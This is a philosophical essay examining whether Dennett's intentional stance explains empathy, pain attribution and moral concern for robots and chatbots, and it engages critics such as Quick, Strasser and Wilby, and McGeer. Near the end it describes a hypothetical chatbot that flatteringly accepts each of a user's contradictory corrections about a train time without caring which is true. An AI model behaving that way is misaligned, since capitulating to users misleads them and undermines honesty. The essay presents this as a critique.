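Dennett allowed that the moral choice might often be "psychologically irresistible" for someone who has already chosen to adopt the intentional stance. This fits the owner of the household robot, who can't bring herself to press the switch. In Dennett's view, pressing it would not be a logical mistake, because he thought moral commitment depends on a person's ends and desires and that nobody can prove it right or wrong.

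Dennett also did not think that tender feelings amount to moral commitment. People can care about flowers, coins or cars without regarding them as having a point of view. He concluded that "Reason, not regard" distinguishes the intentional stance from the mechanical ones. Robbins and Jack hold that the nurse's wince is part of how she recognises her patient's pain. Dennett's distinctions suggest that the wince is only her reaction to the pain, which she could have recognised without wincing.

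The weak point is the commitment itself, which Dennett said little about in 1973. MacKay's Joe is owed protection from tampering, and so is a baby. But most of Dennett's paper is about responsibility, which babies don't have.

### Persons, babies and the insane

In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett (1976) discussed six conditions that something must meet to be a person. It must be rational, others must ascribe mental states to it, and they must take a certain stance towards it. It must also be able to return that stance, communicate in words, and be conscious in some special way. Dennett thought these conditions necessary but declined to call them sufficient, because he regarded personhood as an ideal that human beings only approach.

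Under the condition about stance, being treated as a person by others is part of what makes something a person. Dennett compared this with being chic, since the chic are those who can get other people who think themselves chic to accept them. If this were the only condition, we could grant or withhold personhood as we pleased, which the remaining conditions are supposed to prevent.

The most important step for the sufficiency view is Dennett's move from beliefs and desires to consciousness. He starts with the ability to take the intentional stance toward others in return, which requires beliefs and desires about their beliefs and desires. A correspondent, Peter Ashley, had told him about a dog that wanted the chair Ashley was sitting in. She whimpered without success, then went to the front door and scratched it. When Ashley got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. The dog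 seems to have wanted Ashley to believe falsely that she wanted to go out, but Dennett points out that she may simply have learned that scratching brings him to the door. Her behavior would require the more sophisticated explanation only if she had done something new, such as growling suspiciously at the window.

Talking requires another layer. According to the philosopher H. P. Grice, a speaker who means something intends her listener to respond in a certain way, partly because he recognises that intention. Few people ever think this consciously, and Dennett observes that his account has not yet mentioned consciousness. He introduces it only when he describes a person taking towards herself the stance she takes towards others. She asks what her reasons are, finds some of her desires unsatisfactory, and tries to argue or bribe herself into better ones.

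In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett applied the idea of intentional states about other intentional states to machines. He wrote that a morally responsible machine would need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He saw little sign of these in Deep Blue, despite its skill at chess.

This is a plausible account of what it takes to answer for one's actions, but it doesn't explain why someone's toothache should matter to us. Dennett says that we deny infants personhood, or at least crucial elements of it, and that the language condition conveniently excuses animals from moral responsibility. Yet people comfort infants, and they think it wrong to torment a dog. If the personal stance applies only to beings who satisfy all six conditions, it can't explain either attitude. A defender of Dennett would do better to rely on the broader sense of moral commitment that MacKay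 had in mind. We can recognise that a baby wants milk and accept that we must not hurt it, without expecting it to give reasons for its actions.

The remark about the insane man that Theriault and Young quote comes from this paper, where Dennett uses it to distinguish two notions of a person. The metaphysical notion is of an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent, and the moral notion is of an accountable agent with both rights and responsibilities. Dennett says we still treat the insane man as a person in one sense of the word.

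Theriault and Young infer that moral concern survives, but Dennett's wording suggests almost the opposite. In his description, we still see the man as an agent, but he loses his accountability and most of his rights. Dennett would presumably still have objected to cruelty, but he doesn't explain why in this passage. In 1973 he had also described an attendant manipulating a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. That attendant has given up the intentional stance for the design stance, and Dennett thought the result was radically unlike ordinary human relations.

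Theriault and Young could fairly reply that Dennett's own definition of a metaphysical person includes "feeling". If feeling is more than belief and desire, then by calling the insane man a metaphysical person, Dennett attributes to him what they say his theory lacks. Dennett needed an account of feeling to answer them.

### Building a robot that feels pain

Dennett's *Why You Can't Make a Computer that Feels Pain* (1978), which also appears in his collection *Brainstorms*, begins with a computer program that simulates pain by printing descriptions. When someone types that an anvil has fallen on the left foot of a person called S, the program replies that S jumps about on his right foot, screaming.

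Dennett imagines a sceptic who objects that a program simulating pain covers only behaviour. The programmers add nerve activity, distraction, a memory of the pain, a line stating that there is a pain in the subject's left foot, and a vivid description of how it throbs. The sceptic still objects that nothing painful is happening in the computer. Dennett answers that a computer simulating a hurricane has no low air pressure inside it either, and nobody considers that a flaw in the simulation.

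In Dennett's thought experiment, the sceptic asks for a machine that actually has pains. The programmers turn their program into the control system of a robot. A flywheel makes it tremble, it says where it hurts, and it ducks when objects fall towards it. A light marked "dull throb" comes on whenever a person would feel one, together with all the other effects of a dull throb. The sceptic objects that a light isn't a throb. But he has already accepted a typewriter in place of a mouth and would have accepted titanium legs, and the light, or whatever turns it on, has every effect he required of pain. Dennett concludes that the sceptic wanted real pain, synthesised as the chemist Friedrich Wöhler synthesised urea in 1828.

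Dennett thinks part of the trouble is that pain is an ethical and social concept as well as a psychological one. Pain is a little like Château Latour, which has to come from a particular place, whereas anyone can make real vodka almost anywhere out of almost anything. We connect pain with death and with soft, fragile bodies, and it helps to settle who belongs to our moral community. Dennett says that nobody can judge whether a robot is in pain without asking what we might owe it, which comes close to Gough's view. But Dennett also calls the point a bit of a red herring. He suggests that if the robot were good enough, we might commiserate with it and stop worrying about where it came from.

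The larger problem is that our ideas about pain conflict. Dennett describes two routes for pain signals in the brain. An older one runs through the limbic system and makes us averse to the pain, while a newer one runs to the cortex and lets us sense where the pain is and what it is like. Patients on morphine, and some who have had lobotomies, report intense pain but say they don't mind it. Most of us believe that a person can't be wrong about being in pain, and that pain is awful. If these patients sincerely believe they are in pain, we have to give up at least one of those beliefs.

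Strictly speaking, nothing could satisfy an inconsistent concept, so the computer's failure to do so is poor evidence that pain contains something no machine could have. Dennett expected scientists eventually to replace the ordinary concept of pain with a better theory. He thought that engineers could build a robot to fit that theory and that thoughtful people would not kick the robot.

### Is anything left over?

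Many philosophers say that experiences have *qualia*, the qualities that make up what it is like to have them, such as the particular nastiness of a toothache. They often describe these qualities as private and impossible to put into words. Dennett wanted such talk to become as embarrassing as talk of the "vital force" that biologists once invoked to explain life. He accepted that teeth hurt, but denied that the hurting includes an indescribable quality beyond a person's judgements about it and her dispositions to react.

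In *Brainstorms*, Dennett illustrates the argument with a man who can't bear having his teeth drilled and undergoes a treatment to raise his pain threshold. Afterwards the man might say that the drilling hurts as much as ever but he can now stand it easily, or that it hurts less. These are different claims, but he can't tell which is true by comparing last year's pain directly with today's. He has only his present inclination to describe the change one way rather than the other. Dennett thinks that this inclination is some evidence, and that brain research could support it by showing, for example, that the early signals were as strong as before but had less effect on the man's goals. An inner quality that the man consults in private adds nothing to this evidence.

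Dennett also imagines a man who has every ordinary cause and effect of pain but lacks whatever extra ingredient would make it real. The man believes he is in pain. He begs his torturers to stop, gladly takes aspirin, and says it was a relief. Dennett remarks that he wouldn't like the job of telling this man he is lucky not to be in real pain.

Someone who denies that experience has an inner quality must still make sense of what people say about their experience. Dennett's method for this is heterophenomenology, the study of someone's experience from the outside. An investigator records what a subject says and interprets it as the sincere testimony of a rational speaker, which means taking the intentional stance towards the subject. The investigator then compiles an account of how things seem to the subject. The subject has the last word on how things seem to her, but not on what goes on inside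 her to make them seem that way. Dennett likens the investigator to an anthropologist studying people who believe in a forest god. The anthropologist can record everything they believe about the god without taking a side on whether he exists, and then look for whatever explains the belief.

An experiment by Lackner and Garrett, which Dennett discusses in *Brainstorms*, shows why he limits the speaker's authority. Volunteers wore headphones that played something different to each ear, and they attended to only one ear. In that ear they heard ambiguous sentences such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack." Some also heard a clue in the other ear, such as "He extinguished the lantern." They couldn't report the clue, but they chose the meaning that matched it more often than a control group did, so they had understood words they weren't aware of hearing.

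Together, these ideas give an argument for the sufficiency view. When a dentist attributes pain to a patient, she supposes that he has registered damage to a tooth, believes that it hurts and wants it to stop. She also expects him to wince and to have trouble following a conversation. The intentional stance covers his beliefs and desires, and the design stance covers the wincing and distraction, which depend on how human beings work. Suppose she adds that the pain *feels like something* to him. If Dennett is right, she has either repeated part of what she already said or named a quality that makes no difference to anything the patient does, says or believes about himself. Attributing experience would then mean attributing more states of the kinds these two stances already cover.

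Dennett's analysis of pain is at least a serious contender as an account of pain itself, but it has a gap as an account of *attribution*, because people needn't attribute what he thinks is really there. He concedes that, to a sufferer, nothing is more intuitive than that the pain is "a brute presence", separate from anything she perceives or believes. If people think of their own pains this way, they presumably think of other people's pains this way too. They may be as mistaken as the believers in the forest god and still be doing something special when they attribute pain. A defender of Dennett can answer that a mistaken belief about a mysterious quality is still just a belief, and that holding it doesn't require a new stance. That is true, but Dennett's analysis can't settle whether people use a separate psychological capacity to form such beliefs.

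### Counterfeit people

Late in his life, Dennett became alarmed at how easily machines could exploit the intentional stance. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he warned against "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human beings in conversation. He wanted governments to punish those who make them or pass them on, as they punish counterfeiters of money, and he wanted technical markings that would identify the fakes. He wrote that people naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as a person. He identified this habit with the intentional stance and thought that even experts could hardly resist it.

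Fifty years earlier, Dennett had called the intentional stance a choice and had insisted that treating something as a person was a further choice. The essay blurs both points. His older distinction describes the danger better, because attributing beliefs and desires to a chatbot may be a good way to predict what it will write next. The harm comes when a user also trusts it as she would an honest acquaintance. Dennett had explained in the 1970s why people are so vulnerable to this. Conversation works only if listeners can usually count on speakers to be sincere, and anyone can influence a creature that talks by earning its trust, honestly or not.

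The warning is much more about trust than sympathy. It shows that Dennett's framework can describe how a machine might draw someone into a relationship, but that description would also fit a swindler who never inspires pity.

### Treating machines as if they had intentions

Papagni and Koeszegi, who study how people interact with robots and software agents, view the intentional stance more favorably. They argue that ordinary users can cope with sophisticated machines in daily life only by treating them *as if* they had intentions. They also consider this ethical, provided users know beforehand that they are dealing with a machine. Dennett agrees with that condition.

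One of their examples is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play the board game Go better than the best humans. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, it made a move so strange that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake, but the move turned out to be very good. Papagni and Koeszegi point out that laypeople could learn from the move by asking what a player who wanted to win might have been trying to do, whereas they could hardly have learned anything from it by studying the program's mathematics.

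Papagni and Koeszegi keep Dennett's strategy but drop what they call his behaviourism, the idea that a system which behaves enough like a believer is one. They think this idea has led to fruitless quarrels over whether machines have minds. In their view, when someone attributes a mind to a machine, we learn about that person, and they prefer the phrase "seemingly intentional behaviour" for what the machine does. A designer can then help people make sense of a robot without claiming anything about its inner life.

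They defend the intentional stance as a way to improve people's interactions with machines as well as to predict what machines will do. For instance, they don't want designers to label a machine's intentions "simulated", because users who hear the word might hold back in the interaction. They also quote Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot Kismet, as saying that people treat it as if it had thoughts and feelings. But none of this explains empathy, since a spectator can learn a great deal from AlphaGo by attributing to it a wish to win, without being sorry when it loses.

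In one respect, dropping behaviourism makes empathy harder to explain. If the household robot reliably acts as a frightened creature would, Dennett can tell its owner that it is frightened in the only sense that matters. If she accepts this, she has a reason to care. Papagni and Koeszegi would have her treat the robot as if it were frightened after someone has told her exactly what it is. That may be enough for her to predict its next plea, but they don't explain why the plea should move her.

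### Has Dennett already conceded a fourth stance?

The personal stance isn't a new way of predicting anything, although Dennett himself called it "a fourth stance". A chess player who comes to regard her opponent as a person, with all the obligations this brings, can't predict his bishop moves any better, and she doesn't attribute a new kind of mental state to him. So calling it a fourth stance doesn't settle the dispute in the critics' favour, as a critic might say it does.

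This reply defends the claim that Dennett's framework is enough, but not the stronger claim in this section's title that the intentional stance is enough, because the framework now includes something besides that stance. Defenders of Dennett should probably admit this. They disagree with Robbins and Jack about what the addition is and where it comes in.

For Dennett, an observer has to see a system as an agent before making a moral commitment to it. Robbins and Jack think that feeling for something can itself be a way of seeing that it has experiences. A father who hears his newborn scream may go to her before he has any idea what she wants. Dennett could say that the scream set off a reflex and that moral commitment came later, when the father wondered whether she was hungry. But Dennett would have to say the same about much of what we ordinarily call compassion, and it isn't obvious that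 the father is less committed before he has guessed what is wrong.

### A judgement that something hurts is not the hurt

In criticism reproduced in *John Searle and Daniel Dennett on Consciousness*, John Searle accused Dennett of denying that inner mental states exist, and said that an account of consciousness without them is like *Hamlet* without the Prince. Applied to pain, the complaint is that Dennett's account includes a patient's judgement that his tooth hurts, his groans and his wish for a dentist, but not the pain itself.

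Dennett had once written something similar. In his paper on pain, he says that when a person believes she is in pain, "the belief itself is not the pain, and it is not awful". He was arguing against philosophers who hold both that such a belief is enough for pain and that pain is always awful. So he can't have thought that pain consists only of judging oneself to be in pain. He would add the other things pain does to a person, such as hijacking her attention, changing what she wants and leaving her afraid of its return. Searle would say that no number of such effects adds up to the pain itself.

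The morphine patients give Dennett some support on attribution. Suppose a patient calmly reports that the pain in his leg is as intense as ever but that he doesn't mind it. Most visitors would probably feel less sorry for him than for the man in the next bed, who rates his own pain lower but is biting his pillow. If so, their pity depends on how much each man minds his pain, and minding a pain seems to be largely wanting it to stop.

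An example that Dennett borrows from the philosopher Lawrence Davis suggests that the intentional stance is not enough. Davis imagines a giant robot run by an army of people who sit in offices inside it and talk by telephone. Suppose their work reproduces every function that a theory assigns to pain. When an anvil lands on the robot's foot, the people inside pass their messages, and the robot bellows and hobbles away. An onlooker who knew about the offices could still predict this behavior by treating the robot as a creature in pain, but she might feel no pity for it and refuse to believe that anything hurt. Dennett admits that there seems to be more to pain than these functions, and he responded by looking for a theory of consciousness that would make that intuition go away.

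He may have been right that the intuition is mistaken. But if people can predict the behavior of Davis's robot well without believing it is in pain or sympathizing with it, then the attribution that guides their predictions isn't the one that guides their sympathy. A defender of Dennett could say that the onlooker attributes pain only *as if*, like a child describing Donald Duck, and would care if she attributed it in earnest. That may well be true, but the defender would then have to explain what attributing pain in earnest involves, beyond using the attribution to predict what the robot will do.

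### Adding empathic resonance

The philosopher Marc Slors has objected that Dennett can't say what adopting the intentional stance consists in without mentioning intentions again. To say that a player treats the computer as wanting to win, we have to credit the player with beliefs and purposes of her own. Dennett can accept this. He thinks the player has beliefs because someone could predict her behaviour by attributing them to her, and the same goes for whoever does the predicting. His explanation of belief always presupposes someone who has beliefs, but he never promised an explanation that a being without beliefs could use.

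Slors has also proposed adding "empathic resonance" to the theory, mainly to explain how mental states can cause behaviour. Dennett's critics say he fails to explain this because he treats beliefs as patterns. Roughly, Slors's idea is that someone watching another person act draws on her own sense of what it is like to act. This makes experience central to the theory, and Slors acknowledges that his amendment conflicts with Dennett's writings on consciousness.

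A defender of Dennett can accept a modest version of the proposal, in which resonance is one of the ways people gather the evidence that the intentional stance needs. Taking the stance requires an observer to work out what someone else believes and wants, but leaves the method open. One poker player may sense her opponent's nerves as a tightness in her own shoulders, while another counts how often he blinks. If both conclude that he is bluffing, they have attributed the same state to him.

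In Slors's own version, Dennett's theory needs resonance to explain how beliefs and desires produce action. That would count against the view that the intentional stance is enough, but it wouldn't help Robbins and Jack much, because they hold that people can take the intentional stance without any felt appreciation of another's experience. They would also need a further argument to get from resonance to compassion. Someone who watches a robot arm reach for a cup may feel her fingers tighten without caring whether it gets there.

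## The view that social interaction is participation, not prediction

Dennett's chess player and the nurse in Robbins and Jack's account are both observers. The player works out what the computer will do, and the nurse feels for her patient, but neither needs the other party to respond. Some philosophers object that people rarely understand each other by observing, and mostly do so by taking part, as they talk, work and quarrel with one another. If that is right, adding a fourth stance would repeat Dennett's mistake, because any stance is something an onlooker takes towards a system.

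Phenomenologists support this objection by arguing that we see other people's experiences in their faces and movements, so we don't have to infer them. Philosophers of joint action start from what people do together, such as carrying a table downstairs, and ask what each person must contribute.

### Seeing that someone is sad

Early in the twentieth century, Husserl's student Edith Stein and the philosopher Max Scheler wrote about how one person becomes aware of another's experience. Stein called this awareness empathy and defined it as the act "in which foreign experience is comprehended", where "foreign" means belonging to someone else. Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, gives the example of a man crying. In Stein's view, an observer usually just sees that he is sad, without inferring it from his tears or imagining what would make her cry in public, though she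 could do either.

This kind of empathy doesn't require the observer to feel anything similar, and it lacks the bodily arousal and concern that Robbins and Jack include in theirs. Quick calls it "basic" because he thinks cognitive and affective empathy both depend on it. To wonder what a man is feeling, an observer must already take him to be something that feels.

Stein thought we perceive much more than emotions in this way. We see vigour or sluggishness in how someone walks, and health, sickness and age along with the body that has them. Quick suggests that a robot, unlike a rock, can show some of these signs of life because it seems to move of its own accord. A humanoid robot also resembles the people we already know.

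Stein seems right about what the experience is like, since mourners at a funeral don't consciously reason their way from tears to grief. But that doesn't rule out unconscious reasoning. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, points out that a skilled chess player sees her opponent's intentions in his moves without conscious inference. A beginner has to work them out. What feels like seeing may therefore be the result of long practice, and the player's brain may still be drawing inferences she doesn't notice. Dennett can accept that taking the intentional stance often feels like perception.

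### Understanding people without a theory

Most philosophers and psychologists have explained our understanding of other people in one of two ways. According to theory-theory, people have an everyday theory of how mental states cause behaviour. According to simulation theory, they imagine being in another person's position and consider what they themselves would think or want. McGeer treats these as versions of one "standard view", because both describe a solitary person who forms hypotheses about others to explain and predict what they do.

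The philosopher Shaun Gallagher has criticised both accounts for treating the observer's position as the normal one. He thinks people mostly understand each other as they interact, through gestures, expressions and their shared situation, and theorise or simulate when this fails. If a guest holds out an empty cup, for example, the host reaches for the teapot. He wonders what she is thinking only if she pulls the cup away.

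People can also predict one another without considering anyone's thoughts. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* mentions personality traits, habits and social practices as other ways of making sense of people. A train passenger expects the inspector to ask for her ticket because that is what inspectors do. Such predictions reduce how often people need the intentional stance, but they still fit within Dennett's framework, since predicting someone from his job is much like predicting an alarm clock from its function.

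A more radical claim is that some of what happens between people belongs to the interaction itself. In *Carving Up Participation*, Zebrowski and McGraw (2022) complain that AI researchers have neglected this. They draw on participatory sense-making, which holds that people make sense of things together as they interact. Suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both step back, and do it again. Neither wants this to happen, and describing one person's beliefs and desires wouldn't explain it.

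But describing both people would explain it quite well. Each expects the other to stay put and moves to get past. An observer who attributes these beliefs to both can predict another collision, so she needs only to apply the intentional stance to each of them and keep track of how each step changes what the other expects.

### Quick's argument about robots

Quick uses Stein and Scheler to argue that people owe moral consideration to some robots. He begins his four-premise argument with the claim that a person's feeling for a robot is real, and of the same kind she might have for a human being, whatever is going on inside the robot. Stein had observed that if someone loves a person who turns out to be very different from what he supposed, his love was still real, though he loved a phantom. Quick applies this to an experiment in which Bartneck and Hu repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study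 with a robot as the victim. They reported that participants showed compassion for the robot, and on Quick's account that compassion was real even though the robot wasn't suffering.

This is plausible, but feelings of the same kind can differ in strength. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports that people show less gratitude, anger and pride, and a weaker sense of fairness, towards machines than towards humans.

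Quick's second premise is that perceiving something as an "experiencing Other", his term for another subject of experience, is the same kind of perception whatever the thing really is. A person can therefore perceive a robot as suffering while believing that it can't suffer. Quick denies that she is making a mistake, since the robot presents her with the same sort of appearances as a suffering human. But perception can mislead someone even when it is working as it should, as when a straight stick looks bent in water.

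Quick claims that when we perceive an action as intentional, we perceive it as coming from an experiencing Other. He argues that intending and willing are themselves experiences, and he quotes Scheler's remark that we can't be aware of an experience without being aware of a self. Stein likewise held that we experience another person's action as coming from a will, and the will as coming from a feeling. Quick's last premise is that we owe moral consideration to anything we perceive as an experiencing Other, so someone who perceives a robot's reach for a cup as intentional owes the robot at least a little consideration.

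The claim about intentional action matters most for the dispute over stances. If Quick is right, seeing something as an agent requires seeing it as a subject of experience. Robbins and Jack would then be wrong to separate the intentional stance from the phenomenal stance, and Dennett would be wrong to think we can take the intentional stance while leaving questions of consciousness open.

One well-known reason to doubt the claim comes from a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle. According to McGeer, viewers naturally explained the movements in terms of what the shapes were thinking and feeling, and their explanations were surprisingly similar. If the viewers saw the movements as intentional, Quick's premises imply that they owed the triangles moral consideration.

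Quick can reply that the viewers were speaking figuratively. He holds that people who say a machine is "thinking" are either using a figure of speech or perceiving it as an experiencing Other, and that only the second creates an obligation. But Dennett's chess player does neither. She means what she says about the computer's plans, in the sense that she relies on it to choose her next move, yet she need not perceive the computer as having feelings.

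A different problem with the moral premise is that it may make duties to a robot depend on how each person perceives it. Quick supports the premise with Scheler's account of brutality as disregarding another's experience despite being aware of it. By this definition, a man who really sees another human being as a log, and treats him like one, is not brutal. Quick applies the same reasoning to robots, saying that someone who genuinely perceives a robot as lacking experience does nothing wrong by leaving it out of her moral thinking. A daughter who sees the household robot as frightened might then have a duty to it that her father, who sees it as an appliance, does not.

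Quick doesn't want to say the same about people. He condemns seeing a woman as a log because it dehumanises her: it takes away her standing as someone who experiences things. But she has that standing only because she really does experience things. So what the woman is like matters, as well as how others perceive her, and presumably the same is true of the robot.

Quick's account could still be right as a psychological claim that people perceive robots as subjects before they have made up their minds about them. He says experiments have rarely tested this because researchers mix up different kinds of empathy. Riek and colleagues, for example, measured people's "empathy" for robots in film clips by asking how sorry they felt for them. People who scored higher on a general empathy questionnaire did not feel sorrier for the robots. This doesn't surprise Quick, since most of that questionnaire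 measures social perceptiveness and the ability to see things from another person's point of view, not how sorry people feel for others.

Quick's discussion of sympathy comes closer to the idea of participation. He draws on the sociologist Candace Clark, who found that Americans treat sympathy as a kind of exchange. Someone who accepts it is expected to offer it later, and people who ignore these rules may eventually receive none. Quick asks what would happen to these conventions if people regularly sympathised with robots and never got any sympathy back. A person who has lived with a robot for years might come to feel that it owes her something, whereas an onlooker can pity it without expecting anything in return.

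### Between tools and partners

In *The AI-Stance* (2023), Strasser and Wilby argue that people already interact with some machines in ways that are neither tool use nor full social interaction. They use joint action as their test case. Philosophical accounts of joint action usually require a great deal from everyone involved. On Michael Bratman's influential account, the participants share an intention, know that they share it and adjust to one another as they go. In *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (2024), Strasser adds that such accounts require people to be good at thinking about each other's minds. Toddlers would have trouble meeting these conditions, yet they plainly do things together with adults.

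One reason for excluding machines is the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that nobody can have a single belief or desire on its own. A person who intends to pour a cup of coffee must also believe that coffee is a liquid and know what pouring is. Without enough of these beliefs, her movement doesn't count as intentionally pouring coffee. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals cooperate without so many connected beliefs. They also think Davidson's view makes it mysterious how children develop beliefs, because a child would have to go from having none to having a whole system of them at once.

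John Searle gives a different reason. He thinks mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion, so a machine made of the wrong material can behave but not act. Strasser and Wilby answer that the way living things are agents may be only one of several. This allows for artificial agents but doesn't show that any exist.

Strasser's own conditions, minimal agency and minimal coordination, are much less demanding. Her earlier chapter, *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?*, suggested that pursuing a goal and having certain social and cognitive abilities may be enough to take part in a collective action. A minimal agent needs to represent things about the world, but it needn't be alive or conscious.

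Strasser breaks coordination down into several abilities. Partners have to anticipate each other's actions, and she thinks "minimal mindreading" is enough for this. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly proposed the term for an automatic, unconscious way of keeping track of others. Partners also have to exchange social information, such as a nod or a pause. At least one of them must have a minimal sense of commitment, meaning that she expects something of the other or feels motivated to do her part. In the most minimal case, only the human has this sense. In *From tools to social agents*, Strasser calls such joint actions asymmetric because the partners need not have the same abilities.

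The commitment can be entirely one-sided, but commitment alone doesn't make something a partner. A carpenter may be devoted to finishing a table with her favourite saw, yet the saw doesn't meet Strasser's other conditions because it doesn't anticipate her movements or respond to her signals.

### What the AI-stance attributes

Strasser and Wilby think that none of Dennett's stances suits a machine of this sort. It behaves rationally within its domain, so the design stance understates its abilities, but it has nothing sensible to do outside that domain, so the intentional stance overstates them. They also worry that people who treat a machine as acting intentionally will go on to hold it morally responsible. They therefore propose an "AI-stance" between the design and intentional stances.

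A person who takes the AI-stance toward a machine attributes instrumental rationality to it, which is the ability to choose good means to a fixed end. She does not attribute reflective rationality, the ability to choose, evaluate and reconsider ends. She may leave the means entirely to the machine, which may be far better at choosing them than she is, but she doesn't expect it to have an opinion on whether the end is worth pursuing.

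Strasser and Wilby use the example of two people making hollandaise sauce to explain why ends matter. If one of them is helping only because a chef is holding a gun to her head, they are not truly collaborating, since she doesn't intend the sauce as her own end. A machine isn't under duress, but it hasn't chosen the end either, because a designer or user has supplied it. Strasser and Wilby quote Dennett on Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He thought Watson lacked ends of its own and would become a colleague rather than a tool once it could fully take part in giving and evaluating reasons.

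They limit the AI-stance to machines that one is interacting with. They say that taking a stance towards a system as an observer differs from taking one towards it as a partner, but they give little detail about how.

### Building a stool with a robot arm

*You Might Like It* (2023), a study of small talk between people and a robot arm during an assembly task, notes that operators have found themselves talking to the robots they work with. Suppose a woman builds a three-legged stool with such an arm. She loads the plan, and the arm holds the seat steady while she screws in the first leg. It follows her hands with a camera and picks up the second leg as she finishes the first. When she drops a screw, it waits. When it tilts the seat the wrong way, she says "other way" and it turns the seat round.

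This meets Strasser's conditions. The arm represents the parts, pursues a goal and adjusts its movements to what happens. It anticipates when the woman will need the next leg, and she anticipates where its gripper will be. They exchange information through her words and its pauses. She also counts on the arm not to let go while her fingers are under the seat, and feels that she ought to finish the job, though the arm need not expect anything from her.

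Halfway through, she notices a crack in the seat. A human workmate might ask whether the stool is still worth making, or suggest turning the wood into a shelf. If the plan doesn't mention cracks, she can use the AI-stance to predict that the arm will fetch the third leg. She can let it decide how to hold the damaged seat, but she has to decide whether to go on. If she treated the arm as a full colleague, she might take its silence for agreement and end up with a stool that collapses.

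The AI-stance is useful advice for her, but it isn't clearly a new stance. Dennett's chess player already takes the computer's goals as given, and no one expects the computer to question whether chess is worth playing. The AI-stance looks like the same strategy with an added warning about which goals to attribute. The worry about moral responsibility doesn't distinguish the two either, since Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that Dennett reserved moral questions for his personal stance.

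The line between means and ends is also harder to draw than it was in 2023. Strasser and Wilby assumed that reflective rationality would need artificial general intelligence, which they thought unlikely to arrive soon. But a robot arm controlled by a large language model might well point out the crack and propose the shelf. Strasser and Wilby could reply that the arm proposes the shelf only as a means to an end its developers gave it, such as being helpful. A human apprentice who suggests a shelf might also be trying to please her employer, though, and we would still say that she had questioned the plan.

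Strasser and Wilby hope their AI-stance will help distribute moral responsibility. Suppose the arm overtightens a leg too quickly for the woman to stop it, and the stool later breaks under a customer. From the design stance, they say, the arm can bear only causal responsibility. From the AI-stance, it could also bear a share of moral responsibility within its limited domain, and they suggest that future research might consider liability insurance for machines. The arm's speed is a good reason to blame the woman less, but it doesn't follow that the arm deserves the rest of the blame, which may belong to its manufacturer. Strasser and Wilby themselves say that it seems senseless to blame or forgive a machine.

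The woman in the example need not think that the arm feels anything, so the joint-action version of the objection gives little support to a separate phenomenal stance. If the objection shows that Dennett left something out, he left out the difference between expecting the arm to hold the seat and *relying* on it to do so.

### Mindshaping

McGeer and the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki offer a way to account for participation without giving up beliefs and desires. They argue that attributing mental states to people also changes those people, a process called mindshaping. As de Bruin describes the view, ascribing mental states is primarily a regulative practice, which people use to bring one another's minds into line with shared norms. Zawidzki describes concepts of mental states as tools that make us better thinkers and more predictable to others, which makes coordination easier.

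In George Washington University's *Mind Games*, Zawidzki observes that people can get along with strangers in an unfamiliar place, whereas chimpanzees who didn't know each other would end up in a bloodbath if shut in together.

McGeer uses chess to explain how this works, focusing on how people become chess players. A beginner has to shape her own thinking to fit the rules and strategies of the game, and she needs other players to correct her. As she improves, she and other players understand each other's moves more easily. If her opponent moves his bishop along a row, she tells him that bishops can't do that instead of looking for a new theory that would predict the move, and they settle which of them has made the mistake.

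McGeer thinks people do the same with beliefs and desires. There are norms for what someone should believe given the evidence, what it makes sense for her to want, and what she should do as a result. If a friend believes something that all the evidence contradicts, we usually ask him how he can believe it, rather than study him as a puzzle. He may give a reason, admit that he was wrong, or at least feel that he owes us an explanation. Each of these responses makes him easier to understand. Similarly, a woman who tells her colleagues that she cares about punctuality will probably become more punctual if they tease her whenever she is late.

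McGeer builds on Dennett's account, accepting that any creature that copes with a changing world must behave more or less as a rational agent would. But a squirrel that runs from a barking dog follows the norms of rationality blindly, while a human being can put them into words, argue about them and use them to correct herself. McGeer thinks this is why we understand people so much better than squirrels, even though human behavior is far more complicated.

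She also finds support in autism. Researchers often point out that autistic people have difficulty understanding others, but McGeer notes that non-autistic people have just as much difficulty understanding autistic people. If understanding people only required detecting their mental states, those who are good at it would be expected to understand autistic people better than this. McGeer attributes the difficulty to the two groups not having shaped themselves by the same norms. However, a simulation theorist could also explain the symmetry, because imagining oneself in another person's position works less well when that person is more different.

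Dennett put prediction first, but McGeer concedes a good deal to the critics by saying that explanation and prediction are usually secondary when people deal with one another. Her account still doesn't need a further stance, because the colleagues attribute the same desire to the punctual woman whether they predict when she will arrive or tease her for being late.

### Correcting a machine

Mindshaping works between people because each can answer the other, which a chess computer can't do. Kasparov would have argued with a human opponent about a strange rook move, but he could not ask Deep Blue what it had been thinking when it made one. Only its programmers, using the design stance, could correct the fault.

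Chatbots based on large language models are a harder case. Their developers train them on human text and also adjust them according to people's judgements of their answers. As a result, the chatbots mostly follow human norms for giving reasons and drawing conclusions, and users can interpret them with skills learned by talking to people. In this sense, training has shaped them much as McGeer says upbringing shapes us.

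But a chatbot might comply with the norms as blindly as the squirrel does. McGeer's account suggests a way to check, because she says a competent participant must be disposed both to learn from other people's corrections and to correct them when they go wrong. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it has given her the wrong time for a train. It apologises and gives her the time she suggested. She then says that its first answer was right after all, and it apologises again. It has accepted both corrections, but nothing suggests that it cares whether the time is right. A chatbot that replied "I've checked, and the train does leave at nine" would be a much better participant, even though it had rejected her correction.

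The user's corrections may not last, either. Unless the system stores them, it may give the same wrong time in a new conversation the next day. Its developers can change it more permanently, but they are usually not the people who object to its mistakes in conversation. A friend who objects to a bad argument, by contrast, also helps to improve how the other person thinks.

Dorsch (2025) considers whether mindshaping could teach a future social robot to represent mental states, keep up with changing social norms and regulate itself by them. He suggests that such a robot could meet the criteria for moral and legal personhood, and warns that it would also need care, which would strain the people who provide it. This is conjecture, but McGeer's account would apply to such a robot without any special stance for machines.

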